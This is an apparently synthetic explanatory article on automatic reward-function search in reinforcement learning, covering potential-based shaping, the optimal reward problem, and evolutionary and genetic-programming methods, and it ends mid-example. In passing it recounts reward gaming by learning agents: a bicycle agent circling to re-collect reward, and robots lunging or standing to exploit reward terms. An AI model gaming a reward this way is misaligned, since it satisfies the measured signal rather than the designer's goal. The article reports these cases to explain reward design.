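# Automatic search for reward functions in reinforcement learning: evolutionary methods, AutoRL and learned intrinsic rewards (LIRPG)

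## Reward functions, learning agents and the two nested loops

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each step, a rule called the reward function gives the agent a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers usually write the reward function by hand. Since the late 2000s, researchers have also used computers to search for it, with evolutionary algorithms, gradient methods and, more recently, language models that write it as program code.

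Searching for a reward function can be worthwhile because the best reward for training is often not a plain statement of the goal. An agent with limited time to learn can end up better at a task after training on a reward other than the task's score.

### States, actions and returns

Suppose a designer wants a simulated robot to learn to walk and cares only about the distance it covers. The robot in this example is the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, which researchers use as a standard test. At each step the agent receives the state, here 348 numbers for the positions, velocities and forces of the body parts, and chooses an action, here 17 torques at the joints. The simulator then moves forward by 0.015 seconds and returns a new state and a reward. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end. Here it lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 simulated seconds, and ends early if the height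 of the torso leaves the range between 1 and 2 metres, which in practice means the robot has fallen.

The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In current systems it is a neural network with weights θ, and π(a | s; θ) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. The quantity the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

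G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 5% at γ = 0.97. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found 0.97 helpful when humanoid robots learned to walk at a commanded speed and 0.99 helpful when they learned to copy human movements. In their survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers often treat γ as a setting that makes training tractable, then report undiscounted totals. The agent may therefore train on one quantity while its designer judges it by another, even before anyone changes the reward.

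Many learning algorithms improve the policy by following a gradient. Write J(θ) for the expected return of a policy with weights θ. Then the policy gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

∇ stands for the derivative with respect to each weight in θ, so the left side is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected return fastest. On the right, E is an average over episodes generated by the current policy, and Σₜ sums over the steps of an episode. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the change to the weights that makes aₜ, the action the agent took in state sₜ, more likely. Gₜ = γᵗrₜ + γᵗ⁺¹rₜ₊₁ + … is the discounted reward from step t onward, and it multiplies that change. Actions followed by a lot of reward therefore become more probable relative to actions followed by little.

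The reward function enters this formula only through Gₜ. If every reward in every episode is zero, the gradient is also zero and the agent learns nothing.

### Why distance alone teaches badly

Suppose the designer rewards the robot for its distance only once, at the end of the episode. The agent then gets one number for up to 1,000 actions, with no indication of which actions contributed to it. A reward this infrequent is called sparse. Tasks that reward only success are harder still, because an arm that has never opened the cabinet has only ever received zero.

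The obvious fix is to reward progress at every time step, which makes the reward dense but still too simple. Early in training the robot cannot walk, and the quickest way to gain ground is to throw itself forward. If it lunges at 2 metres per second and falls after 100 time steps, it covers 3 metres and scores higher than a robot that stands still. Training therefore favours better lunges, and staying upright, which walking requires, is not rewarded in itself.

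So engineers add terms to the reward. The reward in *Humanoid* has four: 5 points for every step on which the robot is still up, plus 1.25 times its forward speed, minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques, minus a very small penalty for hard contacts. Ignoring the penalties, the lunging robot now gets 750 points, and a robot that merely stands through the whole episode gets 5,000. The bonus for staying up keeps the robot on its feet long enough to learn. But it also reverses the designer's preferred order, because standing now scores higher than lunging even though it covers no ground. The robot would have to move at 4 metres per second for speed to add as much per step as staying up does. A robot that walks for the full episode still scores higher than both, but the agent may settle for standing before it discovers this.

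Other terms cover things that distance doesn't measure, such as wasted energy and movements too violent for real motors. Seo and colleagues report that rewards for humanoid robots have often had 20 terms or more. Theirs has fewer than 10, including penalties for a leaning torso, crossed feet and abrupt changes in the motor commands. Each term needs a weight. In *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026), the weights include 2.0 for tracking the commanded forward speed, 2.5 for tracking the turning speed, 1.0 for an upright torso and 0.2 for flat feet.

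No theory supplies these numbers. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends setting the weight on control cost to 0 at first and raising it as needed. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 expert practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward, and 92% said they had used trial and error. The researchers also gave 30 experts a task in a simple grid world, and 53% wrote rewards whose optimal policy was not the one they intended. The experts tended to judge each state and action separately, whereas the learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards. The survival bonus is easy to misjudge in this way because 5 points looks modest for one step but comes to 5,000 over an episode.

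*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) compares agents trained on the bare task reward with agents trained on the benchmark's hand-built reward, which adds extra terms, across 29 simulated robot tasks. The agents with the bare reward generally did worse at the task itself, which suggests that the extra terms help. One of the tasks is a walking humanoid whose bare reward is progress alone, but the comparison pools all 29, and 24 of them are manipulation tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The result is good evidence about sparse rewards but only weak evidence about rewards for progress.

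Lee and colleagues also had twelve graduate students write reward functions for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. One student weighted the penalty on large actions at 1 where the benchmark's engineers had used 7.5, and an agent trained on that reward did worse than one trained on the original. Two others got the sign of the distance term wrong, so the arm earned points for moving away from the cabinet.

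### Four names for rewards

The literature separates the goal from the training signal with four terms.

| Term | Meaning | For the walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| True objective | The measure by which the designer judges the trained agent; "fitness" in the evolutionary papers | Metres covered |
| Extrinsic reward | The reward that defines the task | Progress at each step |
| Intrinsic reward | An extra or substitute reward whose only purpose is to help the agent do well on the extrinsic one | A bonus for unfamiliar movements |
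| Proxy reward | Any reward that stands in for the true objective during training | The four-term sum |

One formula can have several of these roles. Researchers who use *Humanoid* as a benchmark treat the whole four-term sum as the task, so for them it is the extrinsic reward. For a designer who wants the humanoid to cover distance, it is a proxy.

### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to make learning faster. In a famous failure from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward again on every lap.

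Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For a move from state s to state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential measures how upright the robot is, the robot earns points for straightening up and loses them when it leans over again. With γ = 1, these added rewards sum to zero over any loop, so the robot gains nothing from them by riding in circles. With discounting, the added terms still cancel from one step to the next. If the final state has potential zero, they sum to −Φ(s₀) over the episode, which the robot's actions cannot change.

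The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The Q-value Q*(s, a) is the best expected return available after action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from it gives a function that satisfies the equation defining the best returns in the shaped task, so this function must be the shaped task's Q-value. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward can produce a suboptimal policy, except a positive linear transformation of the whole reward.

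This guarantee covers the optimal policy, not the policy an agent reaches after limited training. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with Q-values based on the potential. Shaping of this kind therefore acts as a head start, and how much it helps depends on how close the potential is to the true value of each state.

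Potential-based shaping has sped up learning only slightly on robots. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues put terms for orientation, height and joint symmetry into potential form. They found only a marginal gain in learning speed, though the weights became much easier to tune. They also set γ to 1 inside the shaping term because training was unstable otherwise, and so gave up the strict guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Across the 29 tasks of Lee and colleagues, potential-based shaping did not improve on the bare task reward. The theorem concerns optimal policies, and their agents, trained for a limited time, need not have reached one, so their conclusion that the guarantee rarely holds in practice goes too far. Their result does show that preserving the optimal policy does not help an agent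 that never gets near it.

A search limited to potential-based rewards would never change which policies are optimal for the task, but it would exclude most of the terms engineers add for walking, such as the flat survival bonus and the penalty on torques. Existing search methods also mostly work outside the potential-based form, where a bad candidate can change what the agent learns to do, so a person or program has to check the trained agent against the true objective.

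### The inner loop and the outer loop

All these methods use two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent trains on one reward function, which is fixed or changes slowly. In the outer loop, a search program changes the reward function according to how well the trained agents meet the true objective. The program automates the outer loop that an engineer runs when tuning the walking robot by hand. For example, the engineer trains the robot with a survival bonus of 5, sees it stand still, lowers the bonus to 2 and trains it again.

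Parker-Holder and colleagues write the two loops as a single problem. Let ζ be the adjustable parts of the training setup, in this case the weights of the reward:

choose ζ to maximise f(ζ, θ*), where θ* is the θ that maximises J(θ; ζ)

J is the return under the candidate reward, and f is the score on the true objective, here measured in metres. The survey notes that researchers most commonly take f to be the same cumulative reward as J. This is harmless when ζ is a learning rate, but not when ζ is the reward itself, because the search could then raise f by increasing the survival bonus without improving the agent's behaviour. The outer loop therefore needs a measure that stays fixed while the reward changes.

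A trial is one complete inner loop, which trains an agent with one candidate reward and then scores the agent. A search has a budget of trials and usually reports the best candidate it found. One score per candidate can mislead because scores are noisy. Two training runs with identical settings can end far apart, and a good setup occasionally fails outright. The formula is also an idealisation, because it assumes that the learner finds the optimal policy θ*, and real learners stop short of it. Because of that shortfall, an agent trained with a reward other than the true objective can score higher than one trained with the true objective itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto supplied a formal framework for this in 2009.

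For the inner loop, researchers mostly take a standard learner off the shelf. Four recur:

- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns to estimate the return that follows each action and moves a policy without randomness towards the actions with the highest estimates.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns from such estimates and reuses old data, but it adds a bonus for randomness so that the agent keeps exploring.
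- A2C (advantage actor-critic) follows the policy gradient, with Gₜ replaced by the amount by which the return exceeded a learned prediction.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) does much the same and limits how far one update can shift the action probabilities.

PPO has been the usual choice for training robots in simulation, but Seo and colleagues trained humanoids to walk in less time with a variant of SAC, which took 15 minutes on one graphics card.

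The outer loop can run in three ways. It can sample candidates, score them and keep the good ones, and the classic procedure for that is an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Population: create a set of candidates at random, for instance 20 different settings of the robot's reward weights.
2. Scoring: train an agent on each candidate and measure its fitness, the distance it walks.
3. Selection: keep the candidates whose agents walked furthest and discard the rest.
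4. Variation: make new candidates from the survivors, by small random changes (mutation) or by combining parts of two survivors (crossover), and go back to scoring.

This works for any reward a computer can evaluate, even when small changes to it have erratic effects, but every candidate requires a training run. If the reward is a smooth function of its parameters, another method is to differentiate the true objective through the agent's learning step and use the gradient to improve the parameters while the agent is still training. The most recent method uses a language model, which takes a description of the task, writes the reward as code and revises it based on the trained agents' results.

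AutoRL has two meanings. Parker-Holder and colleagues use it for the whole field of automating design choices in reinforcement learning, from learning rates to network architectures. Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022) use it just as broadly in *Automated Reinforcement Learning*, and a later revision of their overview also covers language models. AutoRL is also the name of a specific method that searches over reward weights and network shapes, which Google researchers published in 2018 and 2019. From here on, AutoRL on its own means the Google method.

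## The optimal reward problem: why a reward other than the goal can serve the goal

Most work in reinforcement learning uses the designer's goal as the agent's reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treated the reward as something to choose, like a learning rate, and looked for the one that makes a particular learner do best at the goal. They modeled this on evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success even though animals find other things rewarding, such as food, play and exploration. A year later, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues extended the framework to agents that cannot observe everything that matters.

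### The definition

For an agent A, the optimal reward function is

r* = argmax over r in R of E[ F(h) ], with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

The formula describes an experiment repeated many times. Each repetition draws an environment M at random from P, the distribution of environments in which the agent should do well, and places agent A in it with reward function r. The agent then acts and learns for its whole lifetime. The notation ⟨A(r), M⟩ denotes this encounter, and the history h records everything the agent observed and did. The fitness function F turns the history into one number, such as the amount of food eaten. E averages that number over environments and over the chance events of each lifetime. The argmax is the reward function in R, the set of candidates, with the highest average.

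Fitness is calculated from the history alone, without using the agent's reward or discount factor γ. Because the history covers a whole lifetime, fitness also counts the time an agent wastes while learning. The best reward also depends on the agent, and can change with a different learning rule or with more random exploration under the same rule.

The distribution P determines what each of the two loops learns. A reward function that must work in many environments can only encode what they have in common, such as the fact that food comes in boxes. The agent must learn for itself where the boxes are in its own environment.

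### Never worse, and sometimes better

The fitness-based reward adds up to the fitness over a lifetime, for instance by giving 1 point for each item of food. If it is among the candidates in R, the best candidate must score at least as high, because the maximum of a set cannot be lower than any of its members. Sorg (2011) states in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that this guarantee fails if the search leaves out the fitness-based reward. The guarantee also applies only to exact averages, whereas a real search has only noisy estimates of them.

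Changing the reward brings no gain if an agent given the fitness-based reward already achieves the highest expected fitness that any behaviour could. A gain is therefore possible only if the agent falls short of that maximum, which is the central point of *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010). An agent can fall short because its life is too short for how slowly it learns, because its model of the world is wrong, or because it observes only part of the world and has a poor memory. A shortfall doesn't guarantee a gain, since an agent that ignores its reward and acts at random won't benefit from a better one.

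### Foraging: an agent that keeps returning to an empty spot

The clearest example is from Singh and colleagues, who placed an agent in a three-by-three grid where each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at random at the end of one of the other two. The agent observes its own location, whether it is hungry and whether it is on the same square as a worm, but it can't see a worm from a distance. Fitness is the number of worms the agent eats in 10,000 steps.

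This agent plans. It counts how often each action has led from one observation to another, treats these frequencies as probabilities and, at every step, computes the best course of action under the resulting model. It assumes that an action it has never tried leaves it where it is. The candidate rewards have two terms:

r = β₁ · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The second term is 0 if that was one step ago, 0.5 if it was two and 0.98 if it was fifty. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change this agent's behaviour, so the researchers only had to search over the ratio and the signs of the weights. They separately tested setting both weights to zero, which makes the agent act randomly.

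| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not tried recently | Mean worms in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The agent rewarded for exactly what its designers wanted did far worse than one that acted at random. At first its model contains no route to food, so all actions look equally good and it wanders until it finds a worm and eats it. The model now contains one place where worms appear, and the best plan under this model is to go back there. But the next worm is always at one of the other two ends, and it stays there until the agent eats it. Each fruitless visit lowers the estimated chance of a worm at the old spot without bringing it to zero, while the estimated chance at the other ends is zero. The agent therefore keeps returning to the same empty square, which explains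 why its average is so close to one worm. Even when Sorg and colleagues ran the same agent for 200,000 steps, it ate fewer than two worms on average.

With the best reward, taking an action the agent has not taken for a long time earns nearly seven times as much as eating a worm. The agent goes through the corridors one after another and eats what it finds, because eating still earns some reward. Its model is as wrong as before and still predicts food at the old spot, but the reward for actions not taken recently outweighs the reward it expects there. The random agent also keeps exploring, but not systematically.

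Part of this gain comes from memory. The agent's observations do not include which corridors it has searched since its last meal, and the term for recent actions is a rough substitute. Sorg and colleagues also built an agent with a proper memory, which tracks where the worm could still be and uses this when planning. With the plain fitness-based reward, it ate 0.1153 worms per step over 200,000 steps, against 0.0745 for the agent with the searched reward. Partial sight alone was therefore not the problem, and adding memory worked better than changing the reward. However, planning over everything the agent might believe takes much more computation.

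### Boxes: a reward that prepares for food

The boxes experiment gives the agent little time to learn. The world is a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Two of the grid's four corners hold a box each, which makes six possible environments. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state and corrects an entry after every step.

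The candidate rewards depend on whether the agent has just eaten and on the state of the two boxes, but not on where the agent is, which leaves seven possible situations. Singh and colleagues gave each situation a value between −1 and 1 from a coarse grid and evaluated 54,000 combinations. In the constant condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and there is food throughout. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first half, so nothing it does in that time can raise its fitness.

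| Situation | Best reward, constant condition | Best reward, step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
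| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent has opened it, so the two half-open rows effectively reward opening boxes. In the step condition this reward is −0.01, which is still better than the −0.05 the agent receives in every other hungry situation. During the 10,000 steps without food, the agent learns the way to the boxes and how to open them. When food arrives, it only has to learn to eat. Singh and colleagues found that this agent's fitness rose at a nearly constant rate from the first step with food. With the best fitness-based reward, fitness rose slowly at first and then faster, because that agent could only start learning that opening boxes leads to food once food had arrived.

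The comparison was fair because the researchers also tuned the fitness-based reward. They let it take any two values, one for having just eaten and one for everything else, and in both conditions the best version gave hunger a small penalty. The agent's table of estimates starts close to zero, so this penalty soon makes every action it tries look worse than the ones it hasn't tried, which leads it to explore widely. A reward of exactly zero for hunger doesn't have this effect, and it did much worse. The best reward overall beat even the tuned fitness-based reward.

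The best reward also changed how the agents fed. They ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both, whereas agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. An open box takes 10 steps to close on average, which is longer than the walk between boxes. The researchers chose the closing probability to make the walk worthwhile, so the experiment shows that such gains exist but not how common they are in environments that weren't designed to produce them.

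Some candidates rewarded opening boxes so strongly that their agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat. The 2009 paper describes a similar balance in a task where a thirsty agent cannot eat and water adds nothing to fitness. All candidates that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst, but the gain peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and held only in a narrow range around it. Candidates that made relief from thirst too rewarding produced agents that seldom ate.

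### When the best reward reverses the goal

Sorg directly varied how long the agent lived. In a grid of the same size, a Q-learning agent can eat worms, which are worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm across the grid as bait to catch a fish, which is worth 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn even with a well-chosen reward, and an agent that eats its bait on the way has to start again.

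Sorg searched for the best reward function at each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best one gave a high reward for eating worms and a heavy penalty for eating fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. An agent with that much time could learn to fish but would have too little left to profit from it, so the penalty kept it from trying. From 26,000 steps on, the best function rewarded fish and penalized worms, which stopped the agent from eating its bait. When the reward was the designer's values, even tuned by adding a constant, agents gained from fishing only once lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. Beyond that length, agents using the searched reward still scored about 450 points more.

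This is stronger evidence than the boxes experiment that the best reward depends on the learner, because only the agent's lifetime changed while the designer's preferences and the rules of the world stayed the same. With more random exploration, the switch from worms to fish happened at longer lifetimes, because random actions make it harder to carry a worm to the water without eating it.

### Matching the reward to the limit

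If a reward helps by making up for an agent's weakness, the gain should shrink to nothing as the weakness disappears. Sorg and colleagues tested this in the worm corridors with an agent that could see the worm from anywhere but could only plan d steps ahead. From the least favourable position, the agent has to plan 8 steps ahead to reach the reward for eating. At d = 0 the agent acted at random whatever its reward, so the search gained nothing. At d = 8 or more, the fitness-based reward already produced optimal behaviour, so again there was no gain. At depths in between, the reward found by the search helped a great deal, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

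They then gave the agent a faulty model. In this version, two squares in the middle of the grid form a dark room, and the agent can't tell them apart. With the plain reward, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward put a weight of −0.963 on places where the model's predictions had recently been wrong, 0.267 on eating and 0.047 on actions the agent had seldom tried. With this reward, the agent took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 with the plain reward and 0.0903 for the best possible agent that avoids the room.

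The researchers designed these worlds themselves, as they did the boxes. Their one test on a standard problem used Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a line. The objective was to finish 50 attempts in as few steps as possible. A reward at each step of roughly the tip's height minus 0.1 beat the plain penalty per step at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest. Height is an obvious hint for this task, so the result supports ordinary reward engineering as much as it supports the theory.

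How far can a reward make up for a bad model? In principle, completely. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, prove it with a short construction. Let T(o′ | o, a) be the model's probability, right or wrong, that action a after observation o leads to observation o′. Let C(o, a) be any table of scores that would make the agent act well. Now set the reward to

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max C(o′, a′)

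where the sum runs over the possible next observations o′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. A planner with unlimited depth adds the expected future value to the reward. That is exactly the amount the formula subtracted, so the planner ends up with the scores C and acts on them.

The construction has a drawback, because anyone who can write down C already knows how the agent should behave. When the reward has one free number for every observation and action, searching for a reward amounts to searching for a policy. The foraging results are more interesting because their rewards have only two or three weights, which are far too few to specify a route, so the planner still has to find one.

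### Why potential-based shaping is not enough

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and in the foraging world that is exactly why it fails. Over a plan of H steps from state s₀ to state s_H, the extra rewards add up to

γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

All plans start from the same state, so the second term cannot affect the choice between them. The first term shrinks to zero as the plan gets longer, because γ is less than 1. An agent that plans without a depth limit therefore ranks its options as it did before. This holds even if the agent's model is wrong. If the best plan under that model is to return to the empty corridor, it remains the best plan under any potential.

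For a Q-learner, shaping is equivalent to changing the starting estimates, whose effect fades with experience. In the step condition of the boxes world, a shaping reward for opening boxes would therefore help only if its effect outlasted 10,000 steps without food. Singh and colleagues argue this from theory and did not run a shaped agent for comparison, so the argument is weaker here than in the foraging case.

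Sorg shows that shaping can fully compensate for a short planning depth if that is the agent's only weakness. Setting each state's potential to the best return achievable from that state accounts for everything beyond the end of the plan. Other rewards then have no advantage, although computing that potential amounts to solving the task. Shaping is not enough when errors arise earlier in the plan, because two paths with the same start and end always receive the same total bonus, while a general reward can favour one of them.

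### A difference of degree

The experiments also bear on an old question in psychology, how extrinsic and intrinsic motivation differ. Psychologists call behaviour extrinsically motivated if an animal does it for a specific outcome, such as food, and intrinsically motivated if the animal does it for its own sake, as in play. Singh and colleagues point out that both kinds of reward come from the same place, since an animal's brain generates all its reward signals, including those for food. Animals also don't learn intrinsic reward by association with food or safety, since children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned the connection.

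They conclude that the difference between extrinsic and intrinsic reward is one of degree. Eating raises fitness at once, opening a box raises it a step later or 10,000 steps later, and trying a neglected action raises it only occasionally. The same search found rewards for all three because all three raise fitness, and the learning algorithm handles them identically. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis base the distinction on how directly a behaviour is connected with evolutionary success. Strictly, even sex only predicts that success, though more closely than childhood play does.

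This is a convincing account of where rewards come from, but the two terms are still useful in engineering, where they separate the reward a search may change from the one it must leave alone.

The framework also qualifies a rule from Sutton and Barto's textbook, that a reward should specify what a robot is to achieve and not how. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for people who write rewards by hand, whose agents often collect the rewards for subgoals and never reach the goal. The rewards in their experiments do include guidance on how to succeed, but the researchers selected each one for the fitness it produced over agents' whole lifetimes.

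### The search behind the results

Singh and colleagues used evolutionary language, but they searched by trying every combination on a grid, since the definition allows any search method. For the boxes, they tested 54,000 candidates in 200 sampled environments each, a total of 10.8 million lifetimes, and repeated the evaluation for several learning rates and exploration rates. This was feasible only because a lifetime consisted of 10,000 or 20,000 simple updates to a small table. In the foraging world, they sampled the ratio of the two weights more finely where the results looked promising. Sorg and colleagues later described the group's early searches as inefficient and exhaustive, and replaced them with a gradient method that adjusts the reward during the agent's life.

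The early comparisons also left out the computation needed to search for a reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call a gain weak if a better reward exists, and strong if finding one is worth taking some of the agent's limited computation away from planning. In a small foraging world, they found a strong gain when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds for each decision. With more time, it was better to use all of it for deeper planning with the original reward.

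Exhaustive search also requires someone to choose in advance a short list of features they suspect might help. Barto and colleagues name genetic programming, which evolves the reward formula itself, as a more sophisticated way to search.

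## Genetic algorithms and genetic programming applied to rewards

Evolutionary search can explore sets of rewards far too large to test one by one. The evolved reward may be a few weights, a neural network or a short program. Researchers have also selected rewards in very different ways. In the earliest experiments, nobody scored the rewards, and agents that inherited a bad one died.

### Goals inherited at birth

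In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), Ackley and Littman simulated a world of plants, trees and predators in which each agent had two neural networks. The action network chose the agent's moves. The evaluation network used what the agent sensed to rate its current situation with a single number. The genes set the starting weights of both networks, but according to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), learning during an agent's life changed only the action network.

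The reward was the change in the rating from one step to the next:

r = e(s′) − e(s)

where e is the output of the evaluation network. If the rating rose, the agent became more likely to repeat its last action in that situation, and if it fell, less likely. This is the formula for potential-based shaping with γ = 1. Over a long period such rewards cancel out, but this learner responded only to the latest change, so the ratings could still steer it.

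In Ackley and Littman's experiments, an agent that inherited a high rating for predators would learn to approach them and die without passing on its genes. Agents whose ratings led them to food survived to reproduce. Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longer than populations that could do only one. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that Ackley and Littman analysed these results only as evolutionary biology, so they left open whether the method could help with a designer's task.

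### Robots that exchange rewards

In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning* (Uchibe and Doya, 2008), three real robots evolved their intrinsic rewards in a 6 by 5 metre field with battery packs and four obstacles. Each robot was 22 centimetres long and had a camera, two wheels and an infrared port. Fixed extrinsic rewards covered avoiding collisions, recharging from battery packs and mating, in which two robots exchanged genes by infrared. The genes held the intrinsic rewards for seeing a battery pack or another robot.

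Each robot learned by policy gradient to raise its average intrinsic reward while meeting constraints on the extrinsic ones. All three learned to collect batteries within about 130 minutes, whereas without the constraints they only wandered around. The evolved rewards encouraged them to approach batteries and each other. Singh and colleagues used the true objective only in the outer loop of their experiments. Uchibe and Doya also used it in the inner loop, which limits the damage a bad intrinsic reward can do.

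Three robots make a very small population, so Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, gave each robot a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling its body. The agents' genes determined their shaping rewards and learning settings, and the agents never exchanged fitness scores. An agent could reproduce only by mating with an agent in another robot, and its chance of having offspring depended on its energy at that moment. Elfwing's *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007) reports that this worked about as well in simulation as selection by a central program. The best solutions also learned about as well in two real robots as in simulation.

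In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, the group also used evolution to tune potential-based shaping rewards together with the learning rate, the discount factor and the amount of random exploration (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2008). One test was the mountain-car task, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. According to Elfwing, the best solution improved performance at the start of learning more than tenfold and made convergence more than 60 times faster.

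These gains are much larger than those Jeon and colleagues saw from potential-based shaping on humanoid robots. However, the learning settings evolved at the same time, so the gains can't all be attributed to shaping, and the figures describe only the best solution. The evolved potentials seem to have been informative, because random exploration fell to almost nothing early in the evolution.

### Birth and death in place of a score

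Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, used a similar principle to study how animals' rewards might have evolved. Their simulated agents look for food in a flat, walled world. The reward at each step is

r = w_food · n + 0.01 · w_act · |a|

where n is the number of food items the agent has just eaten and |a| is the strength of its movement. Only the two weights, w_food and w_act, evolve. They start close to zero in the first agents and stay fixed throughout an agent's life.

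Selection depends on energy. An agent gains 1 unit from each food item, loses 0.001 units per step, and loses more when it moves. Agents with more energy are more likely to have a child, while old or hungry agents are more likely to die. A child gets 40% of its parent's energy and a copy of the two weights with random noise, which is usually small but occasionally large. The child doesn't inherit anything its parent learned, so its policy network starts out random and is trained with PPO.

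Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times. Each run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, and took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics card. The weight for food became positive in every run, mostly above 4. The weight for movement became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two, even though this wastes energy. The researchers suspect that a reward for moving helps newborn agents, which would otherwise get no reward until they first ate, but becomes a handicap once they can forage.

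Selection was weaker where food was easy to get. In a smaller world with the same food supply, agents ate more than four times as much per step. The food weight rarely became large there, and the movement weight showed no clear trend. When the food kept moving from corner to corner, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

No central program selected agents, but the researchers still influenced selection by tuning the birth and death rates to keep about 130 to 150 agents alive. When they doubled the energy agents used to move, the population died out in all ten test runs.

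In this simulation, each agent keeps the same reward function for life. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) also uses a simplified ecosystem, but tests an algorithm that keeps updating the reward function.

### The Hungry-Thirsty task and rewards as programs

A designer with a particular task can evaluate reward functions more directly by score than by survival. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) kept the outer loop of Singh and colleagues but replaced the grid of candidate rewards with evolving programs.

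They tested the method on the Hungry-Thirsty task, which Singh and colleagues had introduced the year before. It takes place in the same four-room grid as the boxes experiment. Food is in one corner and water in another (12 possible arrangements), and both stay in place for the agent's whole life. Eating stops hunger for one step, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Drinking stops thirst for one step, and on every step after that the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to it, so an agent rewarded only for eating gets no credit for drinking until it also eats.

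The candidate rewards were programs in Push, which Spector, in *Genetic Programming with Push*, describes as a language for programs that evolve. Push programs keep their data on stacks. An instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack and puts its result back there. Suppose H is 1 when the agent is hungry and T is 1 when it is thirsty, and consider this made-up example:

1 H − T 0.04 × −

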